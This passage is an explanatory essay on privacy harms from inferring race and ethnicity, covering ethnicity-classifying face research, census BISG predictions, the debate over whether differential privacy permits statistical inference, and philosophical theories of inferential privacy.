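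Wiley defended the paper in 2019, saying that it was about a technology, not a use of it, and that research on face recognition benefits from including people who are not White. IPVM replied that the paper was not about recognising individuals, since it had found these facial regions useful only for recognising ethnicity. Wiley published an expression of concern about the data in September 2020.

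A year later, Curtin University in Australia, where one of the researchers had worked, found that he had not obtained informed consent or the required ethics approval. The consent form had not told the students that the study would be used to identify ethnic groups. Curtin asked Wiley to retract the paper. In January 2022 Wiley instead removed the researcher's affiliation with Curtin and added a note stating that Dalian Minzu University had approved the research. IEEE, a professional society for engineers, retracted another study based on the same photographs because the researchers had deleted the database and had not answered questions about consent.

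Both publishers focused on how the researchers had treated the 300 students. But a classifier of this kind mainly threatens people outside its training set, so even proper consent from the students would not have protected Uyghurs in Sanmenxia. Yves Moreau, an engineering professor at KU Leuven in Belgium who campaigned for the retraction, objects to the purpose of the research. He questions whether anyone needs models that track vulnerable groups, and thinks that researchers who call technology neutral are avoiding responsibility.

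### People who do not disclose their origin

Some people avoid discrimination by keeping their origin to themselves. Vera Zhou, a student at the University of Washington, belongs to the Hui, a Muslim minority in China. She could pass as Han, and at checkpoints in Xinjiang she used to pretend that she had forgotten her identity card. At a shopping centre in 2019, she forgot to do this, scanned her card and looked into the camera. An alarm sounded and guards pulled her aside, according to ChinaFile's *‘Because There Were Cameras, I Didn’t Ask Any Questions’*.

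Zhou's card recorded her as Hui, so face recognition at the checkpoint only had to confirm that she was the person on the card, not judge her ethnicity from her face. But people who saw her assumed she was Han, and she could decide when to correct them. A reliable ethnicity classifier would take that choice away. Citron and Solove would class that loss as an autonomy harm, even on a day when no guard stopped her.

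The same loss can affect people who have never hidden anything. If a model infers from a chest X-ray or a list of charges that Dana is Hispanic, she can't withhold her ethnicity by leaving a box on a form blank, and she may not know that anyone has inferred it.

### Withdrawal from surveys and care

People who fear what others could infer about them may stop answering questions. Citron and Solove give the example of Grindr, a dating app for gay men that shared its users' HIV status with analytics companies. After the news broke, some users told reporters that they would no longer put their HIV status on any dating app.

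The census raises the same fear. In 2004 the press reported that the Census Bureau had given the Department of Homeland Security counts of people with Arab ancestry by ZIP code, which revived the argument over the bureau's wartime conduct, according to Fordham University. When Anderson and Seltzer published their findings about names in 2007, Hussam Ayloush of the Council on American-Islamic Relations told the Los Angeles Times that many Muslim and Arab Americans already suspected federal officials of violating their privacy.

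In 2026 the worry has spread to immigrants. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* describes fears among non-citizens and their relatives that officials will use their answers against them and that, without added noise, outsiders will be able to work out the answers from published tables. A Commerce Department employee reportedly said people worry that "if they answer the Census they will be rounded up". These reports of fear do not measure how many people have stopped responding.

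Withholding race or ethnicity can hurt the people it is meant to protect. If many Hispanic patients at Dana's hospital left their ethnicity blank, the hospital would find it harder to notice that it was treating them worse. Governments can cause the same problem on a larger scale by not asking. The Georgetown centre reports that the administration is circulating a proposal to drop race and ethnicity from the main census form. The Census Bureau cites privacy concerns among its reasons for reconsidering the questions. The centre warns that losing the answers would make unequal treatment harder to detect in voting, employment and health.

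Fear has also kept people away from medical care, although inferred ethnicity was not the main cause in the best recent example. In early 2026 the US government sent thousands of immigration agents to Minnesota, where they used a phone app called Mobile Fortify to scan the faces of people they met and search for them in government databases. The app matches a face to an identity and does not classify ethnicity. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) reports that residents sheltered at home for weeks and that the campaign threatened their access to health care. Minneapolis estimated 4,000 arrests. Residents also feared arrest and force, so it is impossible to say how much the face scans contributed.

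### The evidence of actual injury

The cases differ in where the label came from, whether a learned model was involved, and how well anyone has documented the result.

| Case | Source of the label | Learned model | Documented result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block counts of Japanese Americans, 1942 | Census answers, used to infer where people lived | None | Helped officials intern people |
| List of Japanese Americans in Washington, 1943 | Recorded on census forms | None | Names and addresses given to the Secret Service |
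| Facebook's ethnic affinity groups, 2016 | Inferred from users' activity | Facebook's own automated system | Advertisers could exclude groups |
| Airbnb bookings, 2021 | Hosts' guesses from names and photos | None | Fewer requests confirmed for guests perceived as Black |
| 23andMe theft, 2023 | Stolen ancestry estimates and lists of relatives | The company's own; nobody attacked it | Lists for sale, distress |
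| Police cameras in Sanmenxia, 2019 | Inferred from faces | Yes, run by the police | 2,834 flags in a month |
| Vera Zhou, 2019 | Recorded on her identity card | Face matching | Guards stopped her |
| Immigration agents in Minnesota, 2026 | No ethnicity classifier | Face matching | Arrests and disrupted care, from the campaign as a whole |

In these cases, no one inferred a person's race from a model released for another purpose and then harmed that person. The attacks on hospital, census and face models were experiments that researchers ran on data they already held. Francis and Wagner know of no malicious attack on anonymised data.

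This is weak evidence of safety. A company that screened customers with such an attack would have no reason to announce it, and its victims would see only a refusal or a higher price. Citron and Solove point out that even after a known data theft, people struggle to prove that a particular breach led to a particular fraud. It would be harder still to prove that a company refused someone because of a race it had inferred, and that the inference came from one released model.

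Another explanation for the lack of cases is that attackers have easier methods. Names and addresses identify many Hispanic and Asian Americans more reliably than the white-box attack identified Hispanic patients, and using them requires no access to a model. Governments can often use their own records. In China, procurement documents are a better guide to what the state intends than any academic attack. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) describes a study of more than 300,000 such records by the Center for Advanced Defense Studies, a research group in Washington, which examined digital surveillance in Tibet, the Uyghur region, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. The records show what officials set out to buy, but not whom they stopped or detained with it.

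## Whether a statistical inference is a privacy breach

Researchers disagree about whether inferring a person's race or ancestry from published statistics breaches privacy. Officials made such inferences in 1942 from block counts of Japanese Americans. Researchers argued about the question publicly in 2021, after a team of political scientists and statisticians used the Census Bureau's new noisy tables to predict voters' race.

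### The 2021 exchange

In April 2021 the bureau released trial versions of its 2010 tables with the kind of noise it planned for the 2020 census. Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting*, tested whether the noise made BISG less accurate. They predicted the race of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from each voter's name and census block, then compared the predictions with the race the voters had stated at registration. The table shows the share of voters whose race they predicted wrongly. A higher ε means less noise.

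| Names used | 2010 tables as published | Noisy tables, ε = 4.5 | Noisy tables, ε = 12.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 15.1% | 15.6% | 15.1% |
| First name and surname | 12.1% | 12.5% | 12.0% |
| First, middle and surname | 10.0% | 10.3% | 9.9% |

The Census Bureau adopted differential privacy largely because its own attack could recover the race of 17% of the population. The added noise made almost no difference to predictions of voters' race, which outsiders could still make correctly for most voters. In their first draft, Kenny and colleagues concluded that the new data "may not provide universal privacy protection".

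The noise also hid some voting districts where most voters were Black or Hispanic. BISG had been central to a lawsuit in which a court found that school board elections in the East Ramapo school district, New York, breached the Voting Rights Act. Kenny and colleagues simulated 10,000 ways of dividing East Ramapo into voting districts. According to the published 2010 tables, 6,774 of these maps had two districts where most voters were Black or Hispanic. With the noisy tables (ε = 12.2), 58% of those 6,774 maps appeared to have fewer than two.

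Ten experts on privacy and cryptography replied in June with *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues, 2021). They included three of the four researchers who had introduced differential privacy in 2006. Their example is Mr S, a 40-year-old smoker. Anyone who knows that smoking causes cancer can infer that he has a raised risk, but researchers established the link before he was born and without any data about him. They argue that treating this inference as a violation of his privacy would "define science to be a privacy attack".

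They see BISG the same way, with name and address in place of smoking and race in place of cancer risk. A BISG prediction changes when someone moves house or changes her name, so in their view it describes a relationship between names, places and race rather than the person. On this reading, the team had shown that the noise worked as intended, because it protected individual records and left the population pattern intact.

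The point about moving house is weak. Dana's ethnicity stays the same when she moves, and an attacker who guesses it correctly has learned something about her, even if he would have guessed differently at her next address. The experts' stronger argument is that the pattern comes mostly from other people's records.

Kenny and colleagues later accepted that some of their language was too strong. In the August version of the paper, they wrote that differential privacy "does not necessarily prevent accurate prediction of individuals' sensitive information", a claim that nobody in the exchange denied.

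### Kenny and colleagues' answer

Kenny and colleagues replied at greater length in a commentary, released as a preprint in 2022 and published in a journal in January 2023. They agreed that an accurate BISG prediction does not violate differential privacy, but pointed out that this is only one definition of privacy and that the public and the courts may prefer another. They proposed absolute disclosure risk, the probability that an attacker can infer a person's attribute from the release and everything else the attacker knows. By that measure, a correct guess from BISG counts as much as one from a reconstruction attack.

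They then measured how much the block tables add to a guess based on names. The noisy tables in this comparison use ε = 19.61, the level the bureau finally chose.

| Names used | Wrong guesses without block tables | Wrong guesses with noisy block tables |
|---|---|---|
| Surname | 40.9% | 15.5% |
| First name and surname | 27.5% | 12.4% |
| First, middle and surname | 19.0% | 10.2% |

The top row exaggerates what the block tables add. About 70% of the voters were White, so an attacker who knew only that most voters in the state are White could have labelled everyone White and been wrong about only 30% of them. In the bottom row, which is a fairer comparison, the block tables let the attacker correctly classify about half a million more voters.

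The team also calculated how much the tables changed the estimated probability of each voter's true race. They report average changes of 14-fold for Asian voters and 21.5-fold for voters in the "Other" group, but a maximum of about 11-fold. An average can't exceed the maximum, so these figures are inconsistent and the error rates are better evidence.

Kenny and colleagues found support in a 2022 report that the Census Bureau commissioned from JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. Everyone is supposed to be in the census, so nobody is harmed when an attacker learns that a person's data are included. JASON concluded that the bureau should worry about whether its tables let attackers infer a person's characteristics more accurately than they could without the tables.

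Jessica, the statistics blogger, accepted that BISG differs from a reconstruction attack but sympathised with Kenny's team. The bureau had warned that an attacker with names and addresses could learn the race of 17% to 58% of the population. She wrote that it is hard to expect people to find this alarming and also believe that predicting the race of even more people has no bearing on how well the new system works. One of her readers compared the policy to bricking up the front door while leaving the back door open. She answered that the law requires the bureau to protect its records, whether or not attackers can find the same facts elsewhere.

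### Leaving out one person's record

The experts' reply rests on a counterfactual test of whether the inference would have been as good without the person's record. If it would have been, the record did not cause the inference, and the person could not have prevented it by refusing to take part. Abowd and colleagues used the same test to defend the bureau's reconstruction attack.

Differential privacy turns the test into a limit. Suppose an attacker reads a published result s and wants to know whether Dana is Hispanic (H) or not (N). Bayes' rule gives his odds:

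Pr(H | s) / Pr(N | s) = [Pr(H) / Pr(N)] × [Pr(s | H) / Pr(s | N)].

The first fraction on the right is the attacker's odds before he sees the result, which don't depend on whether the hospital used Dana's record. The second is the ratio of the result's probabilities in the two cases. Adding her record can change Pr(s | H) and Pr(s | N) by a factor of at most e^ε each, possibly in opposite directions. The attacker's odds after seeing the same published result can therefore differ by a factor of at most e^(2ε) depending on whether her record was used.

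At ε = 0.1, that factor is 1.22. Without Dana's record, the attacker might put the chance that she is Hispanic at 28%, which is odds of 0.28 / 0.72, or 0.39. With her record, those odds can rise to at most 0.47, a probability of 32%.

| ε | e^(2ε) | If the estimate without her record is 28% | If the estimate without her record is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.22 | 24% to 32% | 88% to 92% |
| 0.5 | 2.72 | 13% to 51% | 77% to 96% |
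| 1 | 7.39 | 5% to 74% | 55% to 99% |

The last column shows that differential privacy does not prevent inferences drawn from other people's records. Suppose the attacker starts with a 28% estimate that Dana is Hispanic, which is the Hispanic share of the Texas file. He then reads a noisy table showing that nine in ten patients with her hospital and insurer are Hispanic. His estimate rises to about 90%, and it would have done so without her record. The odds he assigns to her being Hispanic have grown 23-fold, although ε is 0.1, because thousands of other patients' records produced the pattern.

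Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, acknowledge that a harmful disclosure can still occur under differential privacy. The promise is that the presence of a person's data will not cause the disclosure, and that the person could not have avoided it by staying out of the database or giving a false answer. If an insurer consults the database before deciding whether to cover someone, her chance of getting cover may still be low, but it will be nearly the same whether or not she is in the database.

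Kenny and colleagues instead interpret ε as a limit on how far a release can shift an attacker's belief. They calculate that at ε = 19.61 the belief could change by a factor of more than 328 million, so the guarantee means little. JASON also found "little guaranteed uncertainty" at this level. Their criticism of the guarantee is right, because the limit on the effect of one record is also far too loose to matter at that ε. The bureau's own attack is better evidence of protection, since the noise cut the attack's success among the most exposed people almost to the level of guessing.

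However, a smaller ε would not have resolved the team's complaint about BISG. Their version of the limit holds for an attacker who already knows everyone else's record, but not for someone who first learns from a table that a neighbourhood is mostly Hispanic. Their own results show this, since lowering ε from 12.2 to 4.5 raised BISG's error rate by at most half a percentage point.

### Why no useful release can promise more

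Statisticians once defined disclosure more broadly, as any release that lets someone determine a record more accurately than they could without it. Bailie, Gong and Meng (2024), in *How Does Differential Privacy Limit Disclosure Risk?*, trace this definition to papers by Dalenius in 1977 and Duncan and Lambert in 1986. Disclosure in this sense is close to what JASON and Kenny's team want to measure.

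Dwork and Naor proved that no useful release can rule out disclosure in this sense. In their example, the height of Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is a secret, and an attacker knows only that she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. If someone then publishes the average heights of women by nationality, the attacker can work out her height, even if she never appeared in the data.

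The same trick works for ethnicity. Imagine that an attacker receives a truthful note: "Dana is Hispanic if the hospital treated more than 5,000 Hispanic patients last year, and otherwise she is not." If he thinks a total above 5,000 is as likely as one below it, the note alone doesn't help him. When the hospital publishes a total of about 6,200, he learns that Dana is Hispanic. He would still learn this if the hospital added noise that shifted the total by ten or even a hundred, or if it left Dana out of the count.

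The general proof uses the released facts to make an encryption key. The writer of the note turns facts that the release will reveal into a random-looking string and encrypts the secret with it. The note is useless by itself, but anyone who reads the release can rebuild the key. If noise makes the published facts slightly wrong, an error-correcting code still lets the attacker recover the same key. The proof requires the release to contain enough information that the attacker could not have predicted, so it does not apply to a blank page or pure noise, from which nobody could learn anything.

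Nobody is likely to write such a note, and Dwork and Naor call their attacker "arguably contrived". They present the theorem as a reason to change the goal from preventing all disclosure to limiting how much each person's participation adds to it.

The theorem does not show that an unavoidable inference is harmless, or that "breach" is the wrong word for it. Although a hospital can't guarantee that nobody will ever learn anything about Dana from its statistics, it can estimate how much a plausible attacker would learn and withhold a table that would reveal too much.

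Frank McSherry, another of the four researchers who introduced differential privacy, wrote a 2016 blog post ironically titled "Statistical inference considered harmful". OpenDP's *cs208 annotated bibliography*, a reading list for a privacy course, describes it as a response to inference attacks on machine learning. Jayaraman and Evans cite the same argument as the common view among researchers, that learning about a population is "science" and so poses no privacy risk. Most of the attack on the warfarin model would count as science by this standard, because it worked nearly as well on patients whose records were not in the model's training data.

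### The case against the test

Graham Cormode had already argued the opposite in *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy* (2010). He built a classifier entirely from differentially private counts. For each observable attribute, such as sex or education, he requested noisy counts of the people with each combination of that attribute's value and the sensitive attribute's value. From these counts he calculated how common each observable value was in each group defined by the sensitive attribute, then multiplied the results for a person's observable values to find their most likely group.

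The noise could hide one person without hiding the pattern. For example, if 2,000 people in a group of 5,000 are men, an error of 50 in the count changes the share only from 40% to 41%. Cormode tested the attack on about 31,000 records from the Adult census extract and 10,000 from a survey of internet users. The sensitive attributes included occupation and marital status, but not race. Even at ε = 0.01, the guesses were better than always picking the most common value. The classifier's most confident guesses were right up to 85% of the time.

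The classifier was about as accurate on people whose records Cormode had held back. Defenders of differential privacy would take this as proof that nobody's record had leaked. Cormode agrees that the guarantee held, but argues that an attack is "in the eye of the beholder", because an attacker who is confident that he knows a person's secret doesn't care whether that person contributed to the data.

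Cormode also answers the complaint that Terry Gross's case is absurd. An attacker needs only to assume that a person's secret is related to her age, sex and other visible traits in much the same way as it is for everyone else in the survey. That assumption is usually reasonable, and it requires no strange fact about Lithuanians. Han and Wang, in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, likewise object that differential privacy treats reasoning from other people's records as harmless by assumption, although such reasoning can reveal private information.

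#### When the pattern is new

A release can make a pattern available for the first time. Cormode imagines a genetic study that costs millions of dollars and takes years. No attacker would pay for it to learn one person's secret, but once researchers publish the statistics, an attacker can build a classifier from them for free.

Jayaraman and Evans make the same point about trained models. In their view, an inference can be defended as only science if the attacker already knows the full population pattern. Their white-box attacker, who had 50 patient records, did not know it, and he learned enough from the Texas network to find Hispanic patients far more reliably. He could not have seen the pattern without the network, even though a company could truthfully say that the network merely reflects the population.

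This makes the smoking example an imperfect comparison. The link between smoking and cancer has been public for decades, so nobody needs a new release to draw inferences about Mr S. The first study to report the link would be a closer comparison, because it would have let an insurer raise premiums for every smoker, including those who weren't in the study.

Under the older definition, that study disclosed something about every smoker in the world, but few people would say that it breached their privacy. This is the best argument for the experts' position. If every discovery about a group breached its members' privacy, the term would cover published medical research as well as the theft of medical records. The argument is weaker when a release has little scientific value and mainly makes people's ethnicity easier to guess.

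#### When records are related

Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala raised a different objection in *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (2011). Deleting a person's record does not always delete their influence on the data. If Bob joins a social network and introduces two friends, the link between them remains after the network deletes his account. Kifer and Machanavajjhala argued that privacy should limit what an attacker can infer about Bob's part in producing the data, and proved that no useful release can do this without assumptions about how the data arose.

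The same problem arises when relatives share an ethnicity. Suppose Dana and nine relatives live at one address, and an attacker knows that either all of them are Hispanic or none are. The hospital publishes the number of Hispanic patients at that address with noise at ε = 1, which shifts the count by about 1 on average. A published figure near 10 would make the attacker more than 99.9% sure that Dana is Hispanic. If her record were left out, the true count would be 9 and the attacker would be just as sure. The inference therefore passes the counterfactual test, even though it reveals her ethnicity almost as clearly as her own form would.

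In Dwork and Naor's mathematics, one person's records can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, and the records of a group of c people by at most e^(cε). Dwork and Naor expect this limit to fail for large groups, since the purpose of statistics is to describe them. There is no natural cutoff between ten relatives and a thousand neighbours, so whoever applies the test has to decide whose records to leave out. That choice partly determines whether an inference counts as a breach.

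#### When the population is small

Bun and colleagues describe BISG as a population-level relationship, which is accurate for large places. On a block with 900 Hispanic residents out of 1,000, leaving out Dana's record would lower the Hispanic share from 90% to 89.99%. If she were the only Hispanic resident on a block of ten, leaving out her record would lower the share in exact counts from 10% to zero, so part of the BISG prediction would come from her own census form.

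The bureau added noise to hide this effect, and the noise hides most of it on small blocks. If the bureau publishes exact counts for those blocks after the 2026 ban on noise, BISG's estimates for people living there will again rely partly on their own answers.

### Disagreements about facts and about the word "privacy"

Much of the dispute comes from judging an inference against different baselines. Bun and colleagues compare it with what could be inferred from the same release without the person's record, while Kenny's team and Cormode compare it with what could be inferred if nothing were released. The table applies both comparisons to cases already described.

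| Case | Weaker without her record? | Weaker without the release? |
|---|---|---|
| Running total of Hispanic patients rises from 212 to 213 | Yes | Yes |
| Exact counts for a block of ten, with Dana the only Hispanic resident | Yes | Yes |
| Noisy count of ten relatives at one address | Hardly | Yes |
| Counts for a block of 1,000 | Hardly | Yes |
| White-box attack on the Texas network, attacker with 50 records | Hardly, on average | Yes |
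| White-box attack on the Texas network, attacker with 5,000 records | Hardly, on average | No |
| Cancer risk of a smoker today | No | No |

Both camps would call the first two cases breaches, and neither would object to the last two. They disagree about the three in between. More data would not settle this, because they differ over whether "privacy" covers what strangers can work out about someone from other people's records.

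Other parts of the dispute are factual. Both sides accept that the noise barely changed BISG's overall accuracy. The results from East Ramapo suggest that the noise can still distort predictions in a small district, so the experts were too quick to assume that it would leave the pattern unchanged everywhere.

How much the tables help an attacker is also a factual question. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that public voter files in six Southern states list the race of about 40 million people. An attacker can look up those voters' race directly, so gains nothing from BISG.

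Neither side measured how much of BISG's success came from voters' own census records. Jessica could not tell whether the team had tried to exclude its test voters from the census data used for the predictions. With exact census tables, the effect would be fairly simple to calculate by subtracting each voter from the count for their block, repeating the prediction and seeing how often it changes. A small effect would support the experts' claim that BISG is not about the individual, while a large effect on small blocks would show that some predictions were breaches even by the experts' own test.

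The choice of comparison also depends on who is deciding. Dana needs to know what her record adds when she chooses whether to answer a question about her ethnicity, while the hospital needs to know what attackers would gain from the whole release before it decides whether to publish. If the hospital adds noise at ε = 0.1, it can truthfully tell Dana that answering will barely change what others can infer about her, but it can't promise that nobody will be able to infer her ethnicity.

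## Ethical accounts of what is wrong with inferring race

Differential privacy protects people whose records are in a dataset. It can't further protect people whose records were never there, and philosophers disagree about whether using the dataset to infer their race wrongs them.

Carol Miller, a hypothetical Hispanic woman, has her husband's surname and does not mention her ethnicity to landlords. After a gallbladder operation in Houston, she posts her bill online to complain about the price. The bill shows her age, diagnosis, insurer, length of stay and charges. A hospital in San Antonio, where she has never been a patient, publishes a model that it trained to predict patients' operations. A tenant-screening firm finds the bill, downloads the model and runs the white-box attack, using a few hundred patient records of its own. It concludes that Carol is probably Hispanic. In this example,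 the firm obtained everything lawfully.

### Whether an inference can violate a right to privacy

In 1975 the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that people give up their right to privacy over whatever they let others see, even by accident. If someone leaves a private picture where a visitor can hardly avoid seeing it, the visitor who looks violates no right. Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, point out that the same logic seems to cover anything the visitor infers from the picture. By that reasoning, Carol gave up any right to keep her ethnicity private when she posted the bill.

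Rumbold and Wilson reject this because they think a person can only waive a right on purpose. They imagine Annabel, an actress who posts her DNA online to encourage others to donate theirs, without realising that it reveals a rare genetic disorder. A researcher spots the disorder and tells the newspapers. Annabel meant to publish her DNA but not her diagnosis, so he violates her right to privacy. They also discuss a real case from 2014, when the British charity Samaritans launched an app that scanned public tweets for signs of suicidal thoughts and alerted the followers of the people who wrote them. Samaritans said that privacy was "not an issue" because the tweets were public. Following protests, it withdrew the app nine days after launch.

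Carol's case resembles Annabel's only because Carol keeps her ethnicity to herself. Rumbold and Wilson's argument covers facts that a person has kept private and that others have reason to think she wants kept private. They say that others must also consider the norms of minority groups, and give the example of a photograph of a married Orthodox Jewish woman with her hair down. Similarly, even if most people make no secret of their ethnicity, a firm that screens tenants should expect some Hispanic applicants to hide theirs from landlords.

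This account is demanding. If Annabel met Sherlock Holmes at a party, he would infringe her right just by deducing her illness from her stories. Rumbold and Wilson accept this, but add that nobody has a duty to avoid an inference they can't help making, and that other moral considerations can outweigh the right.

Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, replies to Rumbold and Wilson with an example. Tim knows that owners of a certain pickup truck usually vote Republican. His neighbour Jones hides his politics but loves to talk about his truck. If Tim knows that he will infer Jones's politics as soon as he learns which truck Jones has, their view seems to require him to look away when Jones drives up and cover his ears when Jones describes it.

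Mainz instead defends what he calls the Inference Principle, under which someone who obtains information legitimately may infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. If every step was innocent, it is hard to see where a wrong occurred. Mainz compares this with Robert Nozick's theory of property, in which a distribution is just if it arose by just steps from a just starting point.

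Under this principle, the firm did not wrong Carol, provided that nobody did anything wrong earlier. If the hospital misused its patients' records to build the model, the principle does not determine whether the firm wronged her. Whether Carol has a complaint could then depend on how the hospital treated other people, which is odd for a right that is supposed to be hers.

Munch (2021) argues in *Don't Look* that there is no principled reason to treat statistical inference differently from familiar intrusions, such as X-raying someone's safe. Mainz answers that the X-ray is a wrongful way to obtain information, while the inference starts from facts that the observer already holds legitimately. This reply works only if the wrong lies entirely in how the information is obtained. Munch thinks that fear of later misuse also helps explain why prying is wrong, and an accurate inference gives a bigot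 the same opportunity for misuse as a look inside the safe.

*The impossibility of a moral right to privacy* argues that no one can have a right against others acquiring information. Acquiring it happens in a person's mind and is not an action, so people can have rights only against particular methods and uses. This argument defends Tim well, because he can't help his thoughts, but it defends the firm poorly, because the firm had to download a model and run an attack on it.

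### Beliefs that are only probable, or false

The white-box attack flags many people wrongly, so the firm has an estimate that Carol is Hispanic but doesn't know it. This matters because many philosophers think of a loss of privacy as someone coming to know a fact.

Munch argues that people can also have an interest in "credal privacy", or privacy against others' estimates. He asks why privacy violations are wrong, and then whether the same reasons apply to estimates. Fear of misuse does apply, because a landlord who wants to avoid Hispanic tenants doesn't need to be certain who is Hispanic. But it is hard to say which estimates should count, since anyone who knows what share of a hospital's patients are Hispanic already has an estimate for each of them. Munch limits the concern to estimates that are high enough, which leaves open how high they must be.

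Now suppose that the firm is wrong and Carol is not Hispanic. Mainz finds it strange to say that a false belief violates someone's right to privacy. Munch illustrates the puzzle with a gay man who all the evidence suggests is straight. People who believe the evidence have not learned his orientation, but they have learned what the evidence makes probable.

Munch offers a way around this elsewhere by proposing that privacy rights protect people against certain forms of inquiry. One of his examples is the US National Security Agency, which seems able to violate people's privacy by collecting their data even if nobody reads it. On this account, the firm can wrong Carol by investigating her ethnicity, whatever answer it gets. If it then treats her badly because of a wrong answer, it does her a further injury, which a proposed legal right to reasonable inferences would also address.

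### The norms of the setting

Under Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information violates privacy if it breaks the norms of its setting, even if the information was already public. For example, a doctor may ask a patient about her ethnicity, but a letting agent who asks the same question is prying. As Rumbold and Wilson summarise the theory, whether a flow is appropriate depends on the kind of information, the roles of the subject, sender and recipient, and the terms on which the sender passes it on.

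Carol posted her bill for people interested in hospital prices. The firm used it to learn something a landlord should not consider. The hospital's patients may also have a complaint, because they disclosed their ethnicity for medical care and the hospital built it into a tool that landlords can use. Tech Policy Press' *AI privacy and the hidden architecture of harm from inference* makes a similar point about online activity, which companies use to develop the ability to draw inferences for purposes far from the original setting.

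In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) use contextual integrity to argue against the view that protecting particular categories of data is pointless because AI can infer everything from everything. They think this view exaggerates what AI can do, but they agree that rules based only on the type of data are inadequate. A rule that protected ethnicity but not hospital charges would not stop the firm from using Carol's bill. Under contextual integrity, the inference can still be wrong because it also matters who is using the data and why.

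However, the theory seems to depend on custom. In a city where landlords had always asked about ethnicity, the firm's inference would break no established norm. Nissenbaum answers that customs can be criticised if they do not serve the purposes and values of the setting. Turning away good tenants because of their ethnicity does not serve the purposes of housing. This answer is reasonable, but it relies more on a judgement about fair housing than on anything about information. The theory also applies less well to what the hospital did to Carol, since no information about her passed through the hospital.

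### Consent from people outside the data

The San Antonio hospital could ask every patient for consent before training the model, but none of them could consent on Carol's behalf. If it had asked Carol and she had refused, it would have had no record of hers to delete. The deletion test on the Texas network showed that withdrawing is unreliable even for patients.

*Privacy Dependencies* (Barocas and Levy, 2020) describes how one person's disclosures expose others through social ties, similarities and differences. If Carol's sister writes about their Mexican grandparents, she exposes Carol through a social tie. The hospital's patients expose Carol because she resembles them. Natalie Ram, reviewing the article for Jotwell in 2022, explains that difference exposes people when most others disclose something, because anyone who refuses looks suspicious. If most applicants for a flat state their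 ethnicity, a blank on Carol's form becomes a clue, like the blank ethnicity fields in the Texas hospital file.

Carol can ask her sister to delete a post, but she can't negotiate with thousands of strangers who have similar bills. De Brouwer (2020) criticises the usual system of notice and consent on these grounds in *Privacy self-management and the issue of privacy externalities*. An externality is a harm to people outside a transaction, such as pollution, and a contract between the hospital and its patients doesn't address the harm to Carol.

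The patients probably don't wrong Carol by sharing their data. People usually can't tell what others will infer from the things they share, and Munch and Mainz, in *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*, think it unfair to hold them responsible for mistakes they had no reliable way of avoiding. A patient in San Antonio has no idea that her length of stay might help to expose a stranger in Houston. Munch and Mainz also consider Peter, who posts online that he has a genetic risk of heart disease. His identical twin, Carl, has the same risk and had kept it secret. Peter may have wronged Carl, because everyone knows that identical twins share their genes.

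The hospital is better placed to find out. Munch and Mainz accept that database owners have a duty to reduce the risk of outsiders re-identifying people in anonymised data, because professionals can learn about such attacks. The same reasoning applies to people outside the data, since the hospital can run the white-box attack on non-patients before it publishes. Munch and Mainz also suggest that people may owe one another stronger privacy laws, which would protect Carol without requiring individual consent.

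### Predictive privacy and group privacy

The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff calls for protection of "predictive privacy". Roughly, someone violates a person's or group's predictive privacy by using other people's data to predict sensitive facts about them, without their knowledge or against their will, when unequal treatment could result. The prediction doesn't have to be correct. The case of Carol, who gave the hospital no data, fits this description almost exactly.

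But it also seems to describe good medicine. A doctor who has seen hundreds of similar patients may infer that a man is hiding a drinking problem, and so treat him differently. A defender of predictive privacy could answer that the man chose to see a doctor and is treated differently for his own benefit. In that case, the objection to the screening firm is largely to its purpose and its likely effect on Carol.

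Other writers want to protect groups as well as individuals. Floridi argues in *Open Data, Data Protection, and Group Privacy* (2014) that protecting a group is sometimes the only way to protect its members. The internment of Japanese Americans supports this, because officials used counts that named nobody. *Group Privacy* (Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot, 2017) collects work on the idea. Group privacy can refer to secrets that members share with each other, as in a support group. For Carol, it would mean a limit on what outsiders may infer about people because they belong to a group.

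*A Theory of Group Privacy* adds that people can lose autonomy and control over their social identity even while anonymous. If the firm advertised flats only on phones whose browsing history suggested a non-Hispanic owner, it could exclude Carol without learning her name.

It is unclear who could exercise a right that belongs to a group. Hispanic Texans have no single representative and may disagree about the hospital's model, which researchers could also use to check whether Hispanic patients get worse care. A regulator could set limits without asking everyone in the group, but would still have to choose between their competing interests.

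The problem is worse for groups that an algorithm creates. Mittelstadt notes in *From individual to group privacy in big data analytics* that such groups need not match the ones that privacy and discrimination law protect. The white-box attack picks out people whose records strongly activate ten neurons. Only some of these people are Hispanic, and none of them knows the group exists, so they are unlikely to organise to defend it.

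### Discriminatory use

Inferring someone's race may be harmless until somebody acts on the inference. Mainz takes this view of Facebook, which can use what people disclose to infer the politics of friends who have never used the site. People make guesses like this about each other all the time. Mainz suggests that if Facebook does wrong, it may be by using its guesses to manipulate voters. On this view, the firm would wrong Carol by rejecting her because she is Hispanic, and the wrong would be the same if it had learned her ethnicity from a photograph.

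This view easily explains why a false label can be as bad as a true one, and also explains why few people object when a clinic infers that a patient might like an interpreter. But Carol would find it hard to enforce a ban on discriminatory use, because she would see only a rejection, not the reason for it. That is a practical reason to restrict the inference, even if it is not wrong in itself.

The view also leaves out a loss that occurs before anyone acts on the inference. Like Vera Zhou, Carol can choose whom to tell about her ethnicity, but she loses that choice when the firm runs its attack.

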